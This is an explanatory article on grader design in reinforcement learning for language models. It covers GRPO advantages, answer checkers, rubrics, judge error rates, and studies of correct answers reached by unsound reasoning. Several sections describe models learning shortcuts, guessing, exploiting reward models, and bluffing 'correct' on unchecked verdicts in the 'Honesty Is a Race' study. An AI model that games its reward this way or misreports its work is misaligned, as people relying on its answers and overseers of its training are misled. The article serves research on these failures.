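# How Grader Design Fails in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models: Final-Answer Scoring, Coarse Scores and Noise

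## What does a grader do when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a question, a grader gives each answer a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers run this stage late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. It has become a main method for teaching models to work through long problems in mathematics and programming.

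The model being trained is called the policy, and one complete response that it samples for a prompt is called a rollout. The grader is whatever turns a response into a score. Papers also call it a verifier, reward function or reward model, depending on how it works. Designers express what they want from the model through the grader and the choice of questions, since the algorithm uses little information besides the scores.

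### One training step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses a school algebra problem to illustrate how people label solutions. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The answer is 14.

Suppose a fairly weak policy samples eight rollouts for this prompt. The rollouts differ because the policy draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. One rollout ends in 14 and seven end in something else. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives the first a score of 1 and the other seven a score of 0.

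A raw score of 1 carries little information by itself, since on an easy question every rollout would get it. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, therefore compares the rollouts for one prompt with each other. Each rollout gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of rollout $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean score, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores (a measure of their spread), and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, the mean is $1/8 = 0.125$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the passing rollout gets an advantage of $0.875/0.331 \approx +2.65$, and each failing one gets $-0.125/0.331 \approx -0.38$. The eight advantages sum to zero.

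(Those figures use the population standard deviation, which divides the summed squares by eight. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training a reasoning model, writes the formula that way. Dividing by seven instead gives +2.47 and −0.35, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice of convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

The algorithm then gives every token in a rollout that rollout's advantage. It raises the probability of the tokens in the passing response and lowers it for those in the seven failures, in proportion to the advantages. The algorithm limits the change in two ways. It caps how much credit the update can gain by moving a token's probability away from its old value, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The updated policy then samples rollouts for new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

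If all eight rollouts had failed, or all eight had passed, every score would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. When a group is almost unanimous, the advantages are large because they are divided by the spread of the scores, which is small, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

The grader has to be automatic because training produces too many responses for people to grade. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the model R1-Zero generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step. Over 10,400 steps, that made more than five million graded responses in one run.

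### Where the scores come from

The simplest grader is an answer checker. For grade-school word problems, *Tulu 3* (2024) used a program that extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the answer key. A match earned 10 points and anything else earned 0. The 10 only sets the scale, which GRPO's division would remove. Other checkers are designed to accept the same answer in different notation. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited one that checks first for an exact text match, then for two numbers that agree to within one part in ten thousand, and then for algebraic equivalence.

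For programming tasks, the grader can run the policy's code against unit tests. If the prompt asks for a function that recognizes palindromes, the tests might check that it returns true for "level" and false for "lever". Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, built small graders of this kind and others for tool calls, in which the policy writes a structured request to another program. A good tool-call grader checks that a request to schedule an event names the right tool and has the right values, while a poor one checks only that the required fields exist.

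Many tasks have no answer key that a program can check responses against. A common substitute is an LLM judge, a second language model given scoring instructions. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to tools the company is now withdrawing, includes a sample judge that gives 1 for an exact match with the reference answer, 0.5 for an answer somewhat similar in meaning, and 0 otherwise. Judges can also work without a reference answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one of their comparison models on a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

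Their main proposal was the rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one particular prompt. One of their prompts asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and why. Its rubric has seven items. Two are essential: the response must name ethanol, and it must explain the difference by the polarity of the two solvents. Three more items are important, one is optional, and one is a pitfall, which the response satisfies by not treating boric acid as an ionic compound. In one version of the method a judge decides each item separately, yes or no, and the score is

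$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. The weights are 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall, which add up to 5.3 for this prompt. A response that names ethanol, gives the polarity argument, avoids the pitfall and does nothing else scores 2.9/5.3, or about 0.55. An answer checker fits the same formula as a rubric with a single item.

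These graders differ in granularity, the number of distinct score levels they can give. The answer checker has two. OpenAI's sample judge has three and the 1-to-10 judge has ten, at least nominally. The boric acid rubric can produce 34 different scores, but a response scored 0.55 isn't necessarily better than one scored 0.51. OpenAI advised its customers to prefer smooth scores to pass/fail ones because, it said, gradual changes in score help the training algorithm identify which improvements matter.

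### What the score covers

An answer checker scores a response only on its final answer, not on the reasoning that led to it. This is called final-answer-only scoring. Unit tests work the same way, with the submitted program as the final answer.

The alternative is process grading, which also scores the reasoning steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic comparison of the two. It reports two separate error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model answers incorrectly. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems for which at least one step of the written reasoning is wrong.

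Process grading comes in several forms. Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a model to predict the marks. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that scores every step, so that a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from that token onward. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for graders, uses a coarser rule in its training experiments. It multiplies two yes-or-no judgements, one on whether the answer matches the key and one on whether the reasoning is sound and consistent with the answer, so a response gets a reward only if it passes both.

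In the fraction example, a correct solution sets $5x = 2(3x - 7)$, expands this to $5x = 6x - 14$ and finds $x = 14$. Another rollout could wrongly expand it to $5x = 6x - 7$, find $x = 7$, and then double the result for no stated reason, also ending in 14. This is an unsound correct answer, meaning a correct final answer reached by invalid reasoning. If it were the only one of the eight rollouts to pass, an answer checker would give it a score of 1, and GRPO would apply +2.65 to every token, including the bad expansion and the unexplained doubling. Under the rule in *PRIME*, it would score 0 if the judge noticed the invalid reasoning.

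A correct answer with unsound reasoning can come from luck or from a shortcut, which is any way of getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

### When the grader is wrong

The checker was designed to compare the final answer with 14, and it did this correctly for the unsound solution above. Graders also make mistakes, in two directions.

A false positive is a wrong final result that the grader accepts. For example, Xin found that the checker with the tolerance of one part in ten thousand accepts 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000. A false negative is a right result that the grader rejects. Some configurations in the same audit accepted an expression but rejected it when a full stop was added. Xin also cites a checker that marked 12/36 wrong because the key gave 1/3.

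The literature does not use these terms consistently. Lightman and colleagues apply "false positive" to solutions that reach the correct answer by incorrect reasoning. Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the label depends on what the designer meant to reward: if the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer with flawed steps is also a false positive. This is reasonable, but using one term for both errors hides a practical difference. Tightening the numerical tolerance removes the error with 10,001, but no improvement to the comparison of final answers will catch the rollout that doubled 7, because its final answer, 14, is correct.

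The true reward is the score a response would get if it were graded on what the designer actually wants. It is rarely available during training, so researchers approximate it with a held-out grader, which plays no part in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies against a single judge and evaluated them with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. They treat the panel as a better reference than the single judge, but not as the true reward.

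Grader error rates can have different denominators. Ray defines the false positive rate as the share of truly incorrect responses that the grader accepts, and the false negative rate as the share of truly correct responses that it rejects. A summary score, J, is the accepted share of correct responses minus the accepted share of incorrect ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Mahmoud and colleagues report that, on medical rubrics, the judge GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9 percent of criteria, with 10.3 percent false positives and 6.8 percent false negatives. These three figures add up to 100, so the error figures must be shares of all judgements. The false positive rate by Ray's definition would be higher than 10.3 percent, because its denominator leaves out the criteria that the response met.

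An error rate also doesn't distinguish random errors from exploitable ones. A random error is unrelated to anything the policy does, like a coin flip that occasionally reverses a score. The policy can learn to trigger an exploitable error, for instance by using a phrase that a judge tends to reward.

### How final-answer checks became the standard

Researchers were training models on final answers before the method had its current name. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues tested a form of it, following a slightly earlier method, the Self-Taught Reasoner. They sampled up to 96 solutions per problem, kept some that reached the right answer, and trained the model to imitate them.

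*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024 to save computing resources. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score. GRPO replaces that network with the group's average score. In *DeepSeekMath*, the scores came from a learned reward model, not an answer checker, and each question had 64 rollouts.

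*Tulu 3* introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, in November 2024. It used the opposite combination, with automatic checks for the scores and PPO for the training. The researchers assembled about 30,000 prompts whose answers a program could check, some mathematical and some with explicit constraints on the form of the response. They also tried adding a learned reward model's scores to the verified ones, but the results were noisier, and worse on grade-school mathematics, so they used the verified scores alone.

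*DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rule-based checks in January 2025. R1-Zero earned credit for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning between the required tags. The team chose not to score the content of the reasoning because it suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would restrict what the model could discover. It also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computing power. R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training.

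That result did much to popularize the method, and Gupta and Joshi list its attractions. The checks are inexpensive to run, they need no human annotation, and researchers widely assumed that they were hard to game. Avoiding annotation saves a lot of labour. Lightman and colleagues needed 800,000 human labels to cover the steps of 75,000 solutions, whereas an answer key serves for any number of rollouts. The assumption that the checks are hard to game has held up less well.

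A grader's score can be flawed in two ways, and training acts on it regardless. The score can leave out something that matters, such as whether the algebra leading to the answer 14 makes sense. It can also be a poor measure of what it does cover, because it has too few levels to tell better responses from worse ones or because it is sometimes wrong.

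## How often do models reach right answers by wrong reasoning?

Estimates of the share of correct answers that rest on unsound reasoning range from about 1 percent to more than half. Estimates are higher for harder problems, weaker models and stricter checkers. "Unsound" can mean anything from a lucky guess to a missing line in a proof, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

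### Human checks on competition problems

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the highest rates of unsound reasoning behind correct answers that human checkers have found. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience examined solutions to 146 olympiad-style problems that ask for a definite answer. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained with outcome-based rewards. The models answered 80.1 percent of the problems correctly but gave sound reasoning for only 39.7 percent of them. Of the 117 correct answers, 59, or about half, had unsound reasoning.

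It varied by source. The students rejected the reasoning behind 24 of 52 correct answers from the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, and 22 of 52 from a public training dataset called OpenMathReasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) they rejected all 13. (The paper's introduction puts the flawed share for OpenMathReasoning at 57.7 percent. In the results table that number is the sound share, and the totals only add up that way.)

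Thirteen is a small number, but an earlier manual analysis of 455 problems from IMO shortlists supports the same conclusion. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that Mahdavi and colleagues found fully correct reasoning behind 12.5 percent of the correct answers from OpenAI's o1, 14.3 percent of those from o3-mini, and none of those from DeepSeek-R1.

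Other human graders found much lower rates. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, recruited 13 judges who had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of national selection for it. For one part of the project, the judges graded only solutions with a correct final answer. Requiring a valid proof as well as a correct answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8 percent and o3's by almost 30 percent. Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4 percent of the time, which implies that each judge errs on about 5 percent of proofs. Errors at that rate can't explain the gap between 8 percent and 50 percent. The studies used different models, problems and grading standards. Dekoninck and colleagues told their judges which omissions to tolerate, while Guo and colleagues counted a solution as sound only if every step followed from what came before.

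Human checking is slow, so some researchers use a language model instead. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and used Anthropic's Claude as the judge. Claude judged that 26.28 percent of the correct responses contained flawed reasoning. In one example, the problem is to find the fewest weighings that will identify a counterfeit among four coins with nominal weights of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The response starts by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. Genuine coins would put 3 grams on one side and 8 on the other, so its later deductions have no basis, but it still ends with the correct answer, 2.

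All these 2025 figures describe models that newer ones have since superseded.

### Six kinds of unsound correct answer

The most detailed study of how this happens is *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, by Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on about 9,000 mathematics problems, scoring only the final answer. They sampled four responses to each of 170 questions from four benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of failure types, and four annotators with advanced mathematical training checked the responses and revised the list.

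| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralization | The response states a general rule after testing a few cases | It checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares it even for all n | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | The answer doesn't depend on the error | It finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |
| Neglected operational preconditions | The response doesn't check that an operation is allowed | It divides by x without ruling out x = 0, and the solution is x = 2 | 34 |
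| Unverified assumptions | An unproven assumption happens to hold | It assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the triangle of maximal area is | 18 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method gives the right number | It cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Miracle Steps | The correct expression appears without a derivation | After some confused steps, it writes x = 1003 with no justification | 21 |

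Some of these failures are more serious than others. The most common type, the unchecked precondition, is a slip that many teachers would let pass with a comment. Numerical coincidences and Miracle Steps are closer to what most people would call getting lucky, and they make up 43 of the 131 cases.

In one question, a model had to undo a geometric process six times. Each application of the process had three sub-steps, and the model counted each sub-step as a whole application, so it undid the process only twice. Its answer was still right by coincidence, because applying this process twice returns every point to where it started. Undoing it twice therefore gives the same result as undoing it six times.

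One response can also combine several types of faulty reasoning. One problem was to find all pairs of functions that satisfy a certain equation. The model guessed two pairs, and both failed at n = 1. It then wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, with no derivation (a Miracle Step), and tested it only at n = 1 (an overgeneralization). Finally, it tried to show that there were no other solutions and miscalculated f(f(n)) as n², but this error did not affect the answer.

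In a comparison of human and machine verdicts, the annotators judged the reasoning unsound in 152 of 403 correct answers from this model, or 38 percent. The rate varied widely by benchmark. Across the combined correct answers of this model and a second one, which Mang and colleagues trained on a rubric-based reward, it was 14 percent on MATH500, 41 percent on AIME 2024 and 53 percent on OlympiadBench.

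### Standard and verified pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Mang and colleagues also computed a verified version, which counts a problem only if Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts the reasoning in at least one correct response. On AIME 2024 with k = 1,024, the model trained on final answers had a verified score of 26.7 percent, 31.2 points below its standard score of about 58 percent. The standard score kept rising as k grew, while the verified score seemed to level off near k = 64.

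Part of this gap comes from the number of attempts. If a model has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching the right answer to a problem by unsound reasoning, it has an 87 percent chance of doing so at least once in 1,024 attempts. The gap can therefore be wide at large k even when few attempts produce lucky answers.

The judge, Gemini, also makes mistakes, so the 26.7 percent could be off in either direction. Gemini flagged 388 responses as unsound, but the annotators considered 93 of them sound. These figures don't support Mang and colleagues' statement that Gemini makes very few spurious accusations. Such mistakes lower the verified score. Gemini made the opposite mistake much less often, missing 9 of 304 unsound responses, but those mistakes count for more at large k, because a single accepted response is enough to credit the whole problem.

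### Does the model already have the answer?

A Miracle Step suggests that the model could get the answer without the reasoning it wrote down. To test this, Mang and colleagues had the model give only a final answer. They collected its top 64 candidates with beam search, a procedure that keeps the most probable continuations as the text grows. The correct answer was among them for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83 percent of problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63 percent of problems where the model reached the correct answer through other types of unsound reasoning.

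Blind guessing would do far worse. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right answer about 6 percent of the time.

Mang and colleagues conclude, by ruling out other explanations, that memorisation from pretraining is probably a significant contributor. They argue that the problems aren't simple, since the model solves fewer than 20 percent of the competition-level ones on a first attempt even when it can reason. The answers aren't easy to guess either, because they range over a thousand integers or over algebraic expressions. The model also doesn't do much worse on OlympiadBench than on AIME, although OlympiadBench has a larger variety of possible answers, which suggests that rough heuristics aren't the main cause.

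The first-attempt score doesn't rule out partial solving, because placing the answer somewhere among 64 candidates is much easier than getting it right on the first attempt. The candidates also look more like the products of heuristics than of recall. For an AIME question whose answer is 468, the paper prints thirteen candidates, including 312, 208, 325 and 1,040. All but one are multiples of 13, as one would expect if the model were combining numbers related to the question. If the printed lists run from most to least probable, a memorised answer should come first, but in the three examples the correct answer comes fourth, tenth and eleventh.

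The difference between 83 and 63 percent is also fragile. The taxonomy contains 21 Miracle Step cases, and if the comparison uses only those, the difference is about four cases.

The model may also have done some real work without writing it down. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined something like a lookup table for approximate sums with features that do addition, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits the way it is taught in school. A jump in the written reasoning can likewise hide computation, recall or both.

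Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link to memorisation is correlational. Their probe shows that the model can often produce the answer without written reasoning, but not how much of this is due to benchmark contamination, meaning test questions in the training text. All four of their benchmarks are older than Qwen3, so a better test would repeat the probe on questions written after the model's training data was collected, which it can't have memorised.

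### Larger models on 32 selected problems

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025, with one response per question and human annotators as judges. The annotators found correct answers with unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The denominators are presumably the number of questions each model answered correctly.

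The four models would probably have had better rates on a random sample of questions, because all 32 questions here can be answered correctly through unsound reasoning, even by a weak model. The researchers chose questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only ever with unsound reasoning. The comparison does show that stronger models sometimes reach correct answers this way too.

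The annotators were strict here as well. On a question about a triangular array of numbers, Gemini and Claude found a repeating pattern by enumeration and used it without proving that it continues. The o4-mini figure may be inflated for a different reason, since its solutions were so terse that the annotators sometimes couldn't follow them.

### Measurements from 2026

Studies of newer models give lower rates, at least outside proof-writing. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, frontier models at the time, each answered every question once. Of the 154 solutions that reached the right answer, 24 (16 percent) contained a false step.

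In 22 of those 24, the argument for the answer was still valid. Eight errors were in exploratory passages or were later corrected by the model, seven concerned side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that didn't affect the result. Only two solutions, or 1.3 percent of the correct ones, lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the model had to say whether adding a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers the resonance frequency. It correctly answered "down", but it argued that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity.

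Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, two language models debated all 237, and the lead author settled the disagreements. The physicists and the models agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79.3 percent of the time, so the count of 24 is uncertain. The definition of an error was also lenient, because it excluded unsupported but plausible claims and omitted proofs. Some Miracle Steps and some patterns generalized from three cases would therefore pass, so the 1.3 percent isn't comparable with the 38 percent that Mang and colleagues reported.

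*AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about workplace documents, offers further evidence that shortcuts are not widespread. Its creators manually inspected all 413 correct attempts by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found none in which the model had read the answer from a file or reached it without the intended reasoning.

Full proofs remain harder. The updated version of *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 75 percent on research-level questions with a final answer and completely solved an estimated 49 percent of the proof tasks, which were graded by the mathematicians who wrote them. The two percentages come from different questions, so the difference between them is not the share of correct answers reached by unsound reasoning.

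Two other figures are easy to misread. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69 percent of correct answers, but it tested older models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It counts a response as flawed if it scores below 0.8 on an automatic measure, so the rate depends on that cutoff. *GRACE* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of responses with at least one unfaithful step still reach the correct answer. The share of correct answers that come from flawed responses could be much lower, because it also depends on how many responses are flawed. For example, if a model wrote 100 flawed responses, 50 of them correct, and 900 sound ones, 800 of them correct, about 6 percent of its correct answers (50 of 850) would come from flawed responses.

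### How reliable are the judges?

Several of these rates depend on a language model's judgment of the reasoning, and a correct final answer seems to make flawed reasoning harder for a model to detect. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to tell whether the model was reading valid or invalid reasoning. The classifier was about 89 percent accurate when the reasoning and the answer were both valid or both invalid, but less than 50 percent accurate when invalid reasoning led to a valid answer. Yeadon and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested eight models as judges. Without the reference answer, the models caught on average only about half of the 24 solutions that reached the correct answer but contained an error, and supplying the reference answer didn't help.

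Judges also disagree with each other. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) had language models judge 105 chains of reasoning that other models had already approved. Most came from science questions answered correctly. One judge rejected 25 chains whose answer matched the key. Pairs of open-weight judges agreed barely more often than chance, while a pair of proprietary models agreed moderately well. No human checked the chains, so nobody knows which judge was right.

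Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used synthetic word problems whose structure is fully known, so a program can check whether every step uses the right quantities. They trained a very small model (124 million parameters) only on valid solutions of up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, 0.5 percent of its correct answers came with invalid reasoning. On the hardest test problems, with 23 operations, the share was 31.6 percent. More than half of those invalid solutions had no arithmetic errors and were invalid only because they combined the wrong quantities.

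Correct answers are unusually easy to reach by luck in this setting, because all arithmetic is modulo 23 and only 23 answers are possible. A program that always answered zero would score about 15 percent. But the experiment involved no reinforcement learning, so a model can reach correct answers by unsound reasoning without having been rewarded for it.

### Does RLVR make the reasoning worse?

We can't tell from these rates whether reinforcement learning on final answers raised or lowered the share of unsound reasoning, because that requires comparing a model before and after training. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, using a half-billion-parameter model that they trained with GRPO on grade-school word problems. They had GPT-4o tag errors in the reasoning and called a response coherent if its answer was correct and it had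 no tagged errors.

On problems that only the trained model solved, about 85 percent of its responses were coherent, against 0 percent for the original model. The original model's score is zero by definition, since a wrong answer can't count as coherent. On problems that both models solved, which allow a fairer comparison, the trained model also did better, with up to 96 percent coherent. But the judge classified only 57.8 percent of a human-labelled test set correctly. Half of that set had no errors, so a judge that never reported an error would have scored 50 percent. Samineni and colleagues also warn that steps can look locally consistent without adding up to a valid solution.

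*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that training on final answers does encourage correct reasoning. It compares models before and after RLVR on a measure much like verified pass@k, with an 8-billion-parameter model judging each response several times. Its theory covers the training prompts and doesn't guarantee that the effect carries over to other problems.

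This is compatible with the large gap that Mang and colleagues measured, because training can increase the number of sound solutions while many correct answers still rest on unsound reasoning.

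## Why does scoring only the final answer reward shortcuts?

An answer checker ignores the reasoning, and GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same credit, so a careful derivation and a lucky guess are rewarded equally when both reach the right answer. If a shortcut passes more often than careful reasoning early in training, the policy tends to learn the shortcut.

### Equal credit for unequal reasoning

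With pass/fail scores, a rollout's advantage depends on only two counts. If $n^+$ rollouts in a group pass and $n^-$ fail, each passing rollout gets $A^+$ and each failing one gets $A^-$:

$$A^+ = \sqrt{n^-/n^+}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$$

As Wang, Basu and colleagues point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), the content of the response doesn't enter the formula.

Suppose that three of the eight rollouts for the fraction problem end in 14. One does the algebra properly, and two find 7 and double it for no reason. Each of the three gets $\sqrt{5/3} \approx +1.29$, so the unexplained doubling gets twice as much total credit as the algebra. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) describes how credit concentrates on the form of solution that appears most often among the passing rollouts.

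Final-answer scoring also penalizes correct steps in rollouts that fail. If a rollout sets up the equation correctly but gets the last subtraction wrong, every token gets a negative advantage, including the correct ones. Because the score doesn't identify the wrong step, training can separate good steps from bad ones only statistically. Steps that appear more often in passing rollouts than in failing ones are reinforced on balance.

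This also applies to search agents, models that look things up over several turns before they answer. Wang and colleagues note that a rollout with redundant or invalid searches gets the same advantage as a direct one if both end in the right answer.

### A guess against a derivation

Suppose a weak model is given a multiple-choice question with four options. In half of its rollouts, it tries to derive the answer and picks the right option 20 percent of the time. In the other half, it guesses and is right 25 percent of the time.

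In 200 rollouts, 20 of the 100 derivations and 25 of the 100 guesses pass, so the pass rate is 22.5 percent. If we treat the rollouts as a single group, each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.86 and each failing one about −0.54. The derivations' advantages add up to $20 \times 1.86 - 80 \times 0.54 \approx -6$, and the guesses' add up to about +6. On average, a derivation gets about −0.06 and a guess about +0.06, so training makes guessing more common.

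The result reverses if guessing becomes harder or the model becomes stronger:

| Situation | Derivations that pass | Guesses that pass | Average advantage of a derivation | Average advantage of a guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, four options | 20% | 25% | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| Weak model, answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 | 20% | 0.1% | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| Stronger model, four options | 60% | 25% | +0.35 | −0.35 |

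In the first case, the incentive to guess is small but grows during training. As the model writes fewer derivations, training has fewer successful ones to reinforce, so the model gets less practice at the skill that could eventually have raised its accuracy above 25 percent.

A derivation can do worse than chance because a faulty one often leads to a particular wrong option, and people who write multiple-choice questions tend to include options that match common mistakes. A model that derives an answer and guesses only when it gets stuck does better. If it solves the problem 20 percent of the time and guesses otherwise, its pass rate is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 40$ percent, by a formula that Wang and colleagues give. Training would reward this more than pure guessing, although half of the right answers would still be guesses.

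Open-ended questions can also have guessable answers. Wang and colleagues sorted the answers in MATH-7.5K, a common training set of about 7,500 mathematics problems, and found that 55.95 percent belonged to categories with a limited number of possible answers. That percentage overstates how often guessing would work. In the largest such category, whole numbers from −10 to 10, a random guess is right 4.76 percent of the time. In the next largest, from −100 to 100, it is right 0.5 percent of the time. By their figures, a policy that knew each answer's category and guessed at random within it would be right on only about 1.5 percent of the whole set. A real model would guess better than that, but working out the answer doesn't need a high success rate to beat guessing.

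OpenAI gave its customers practical advice on this. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for companies that train a model on their own tasks, says "Your task should be guess-proof". It explains that a model can get the right answer by an incorrect reasoning process, which makes the training signal too noisy. It suggests splitting classes into subclasses or turning a multiple-choice problem into an open-ended one. Going from three classes to twelve, for instance, cuts the success rate of a random guess from 33 to 8 percent. (The training platform is among the tools that OpenAI is withdrawing.)

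A companion guide, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, also warns against datasets in which one label is right most of the time. If "compliant" is the right label for 70 percent of the prompts, a policy that always answers "compliant" gets 70 percent of them right, and a policy that bases its answers on the prompts earns more reward only if its accuracy is higher than that.

### Guessing against "I don't know"

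A checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so training on these scores teaches the model to bluff.

The usual remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores $-c$ and abstaining scores 0. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering has an expected score of $p - (1-p)c$, which is positive when

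$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the model is right more than 50 percent of the time. With $c = 3$, the threshold rises to 75 percent. Abstaining is better than a blind guess among four options only if $c$ is greater than 1/3.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what happens when a policy trains on payoffs like these. In one of their tasks, the model has to say whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. A program can check the counterexample. The model can also answer "correct", which no set of tests can confirm.

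For example, one function should return the $n$th term of an arithmetic progression, $a + (n-1)d$, but a faulty version uses $n-2$ instead of $n-1$. The values $a = 1$, $n = 5$ and $d = 2$ are a valid counterexample, because the faulty version returns 7 instead of 9. The reward is $r$ for a valid counterexample, zero for an invalid one, and $b$ for the answer "correct". The grader doesn't check that last answer, so a model can bluff by calling a faulty function "correct" and always receive $b$.

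If the reward for a valid counterexample is $r$ and the model's counterexamples are valid with probability $p$, the average reward for an attempt is $pr$. Bottman and Oblomkov predict that the model will stay honest through training if $pr$ is greater than $b$, the reward for answering "correct". One of their code models started with $p = 0.735$, so $r$ would have to be at least 1.36 times $b$.

They tested this in seven conditions: four with logic puzzles, two with code models and one with abstention. No run above the threshold ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict on at most 20 percent of the test items that call for it.

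Honesty also survived in some runs slightly below the threshold, because the check rewards only valid attempts, which raises $p$ during training. If $p$ rises far enough before attempts become too rare, honesty recovers. In one logic condition with $pr/b = 0.95$, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent. For comparison, the researchers also rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. Below the threshold, honesty collapsed in all nine of these runs but survived in five of the nine matching runs with a real check.

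The multiple-choice example leaves out this race because it holds the derivation's success rate at 20 percent. If practice raised that rate above 25 percent while derivations were still common, training would end up favoring derivations.

Changing the payoffs can also cause the opposite error. When the reward for counterexamples was high enough to make $pr/b = 3$, the two code models called only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs correct after training, down from 80 and 74 percent before.

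The abstention condition used a small model that solved about 70 percent of its grade-school training problems, so the break-even penalty from the formula above is $0.701/0.299$, or about 2.3. Bottman and Oblomkov's payoff ratios correspond to penalties of about 3 and 9. At 3, the model kept answering, although the simple comparison predicts that it would stop. At 9, it ended up answering at most 3 percent of the test problems. A heavy penalty can therefore train a model to claim ignorance about problems it can solve.

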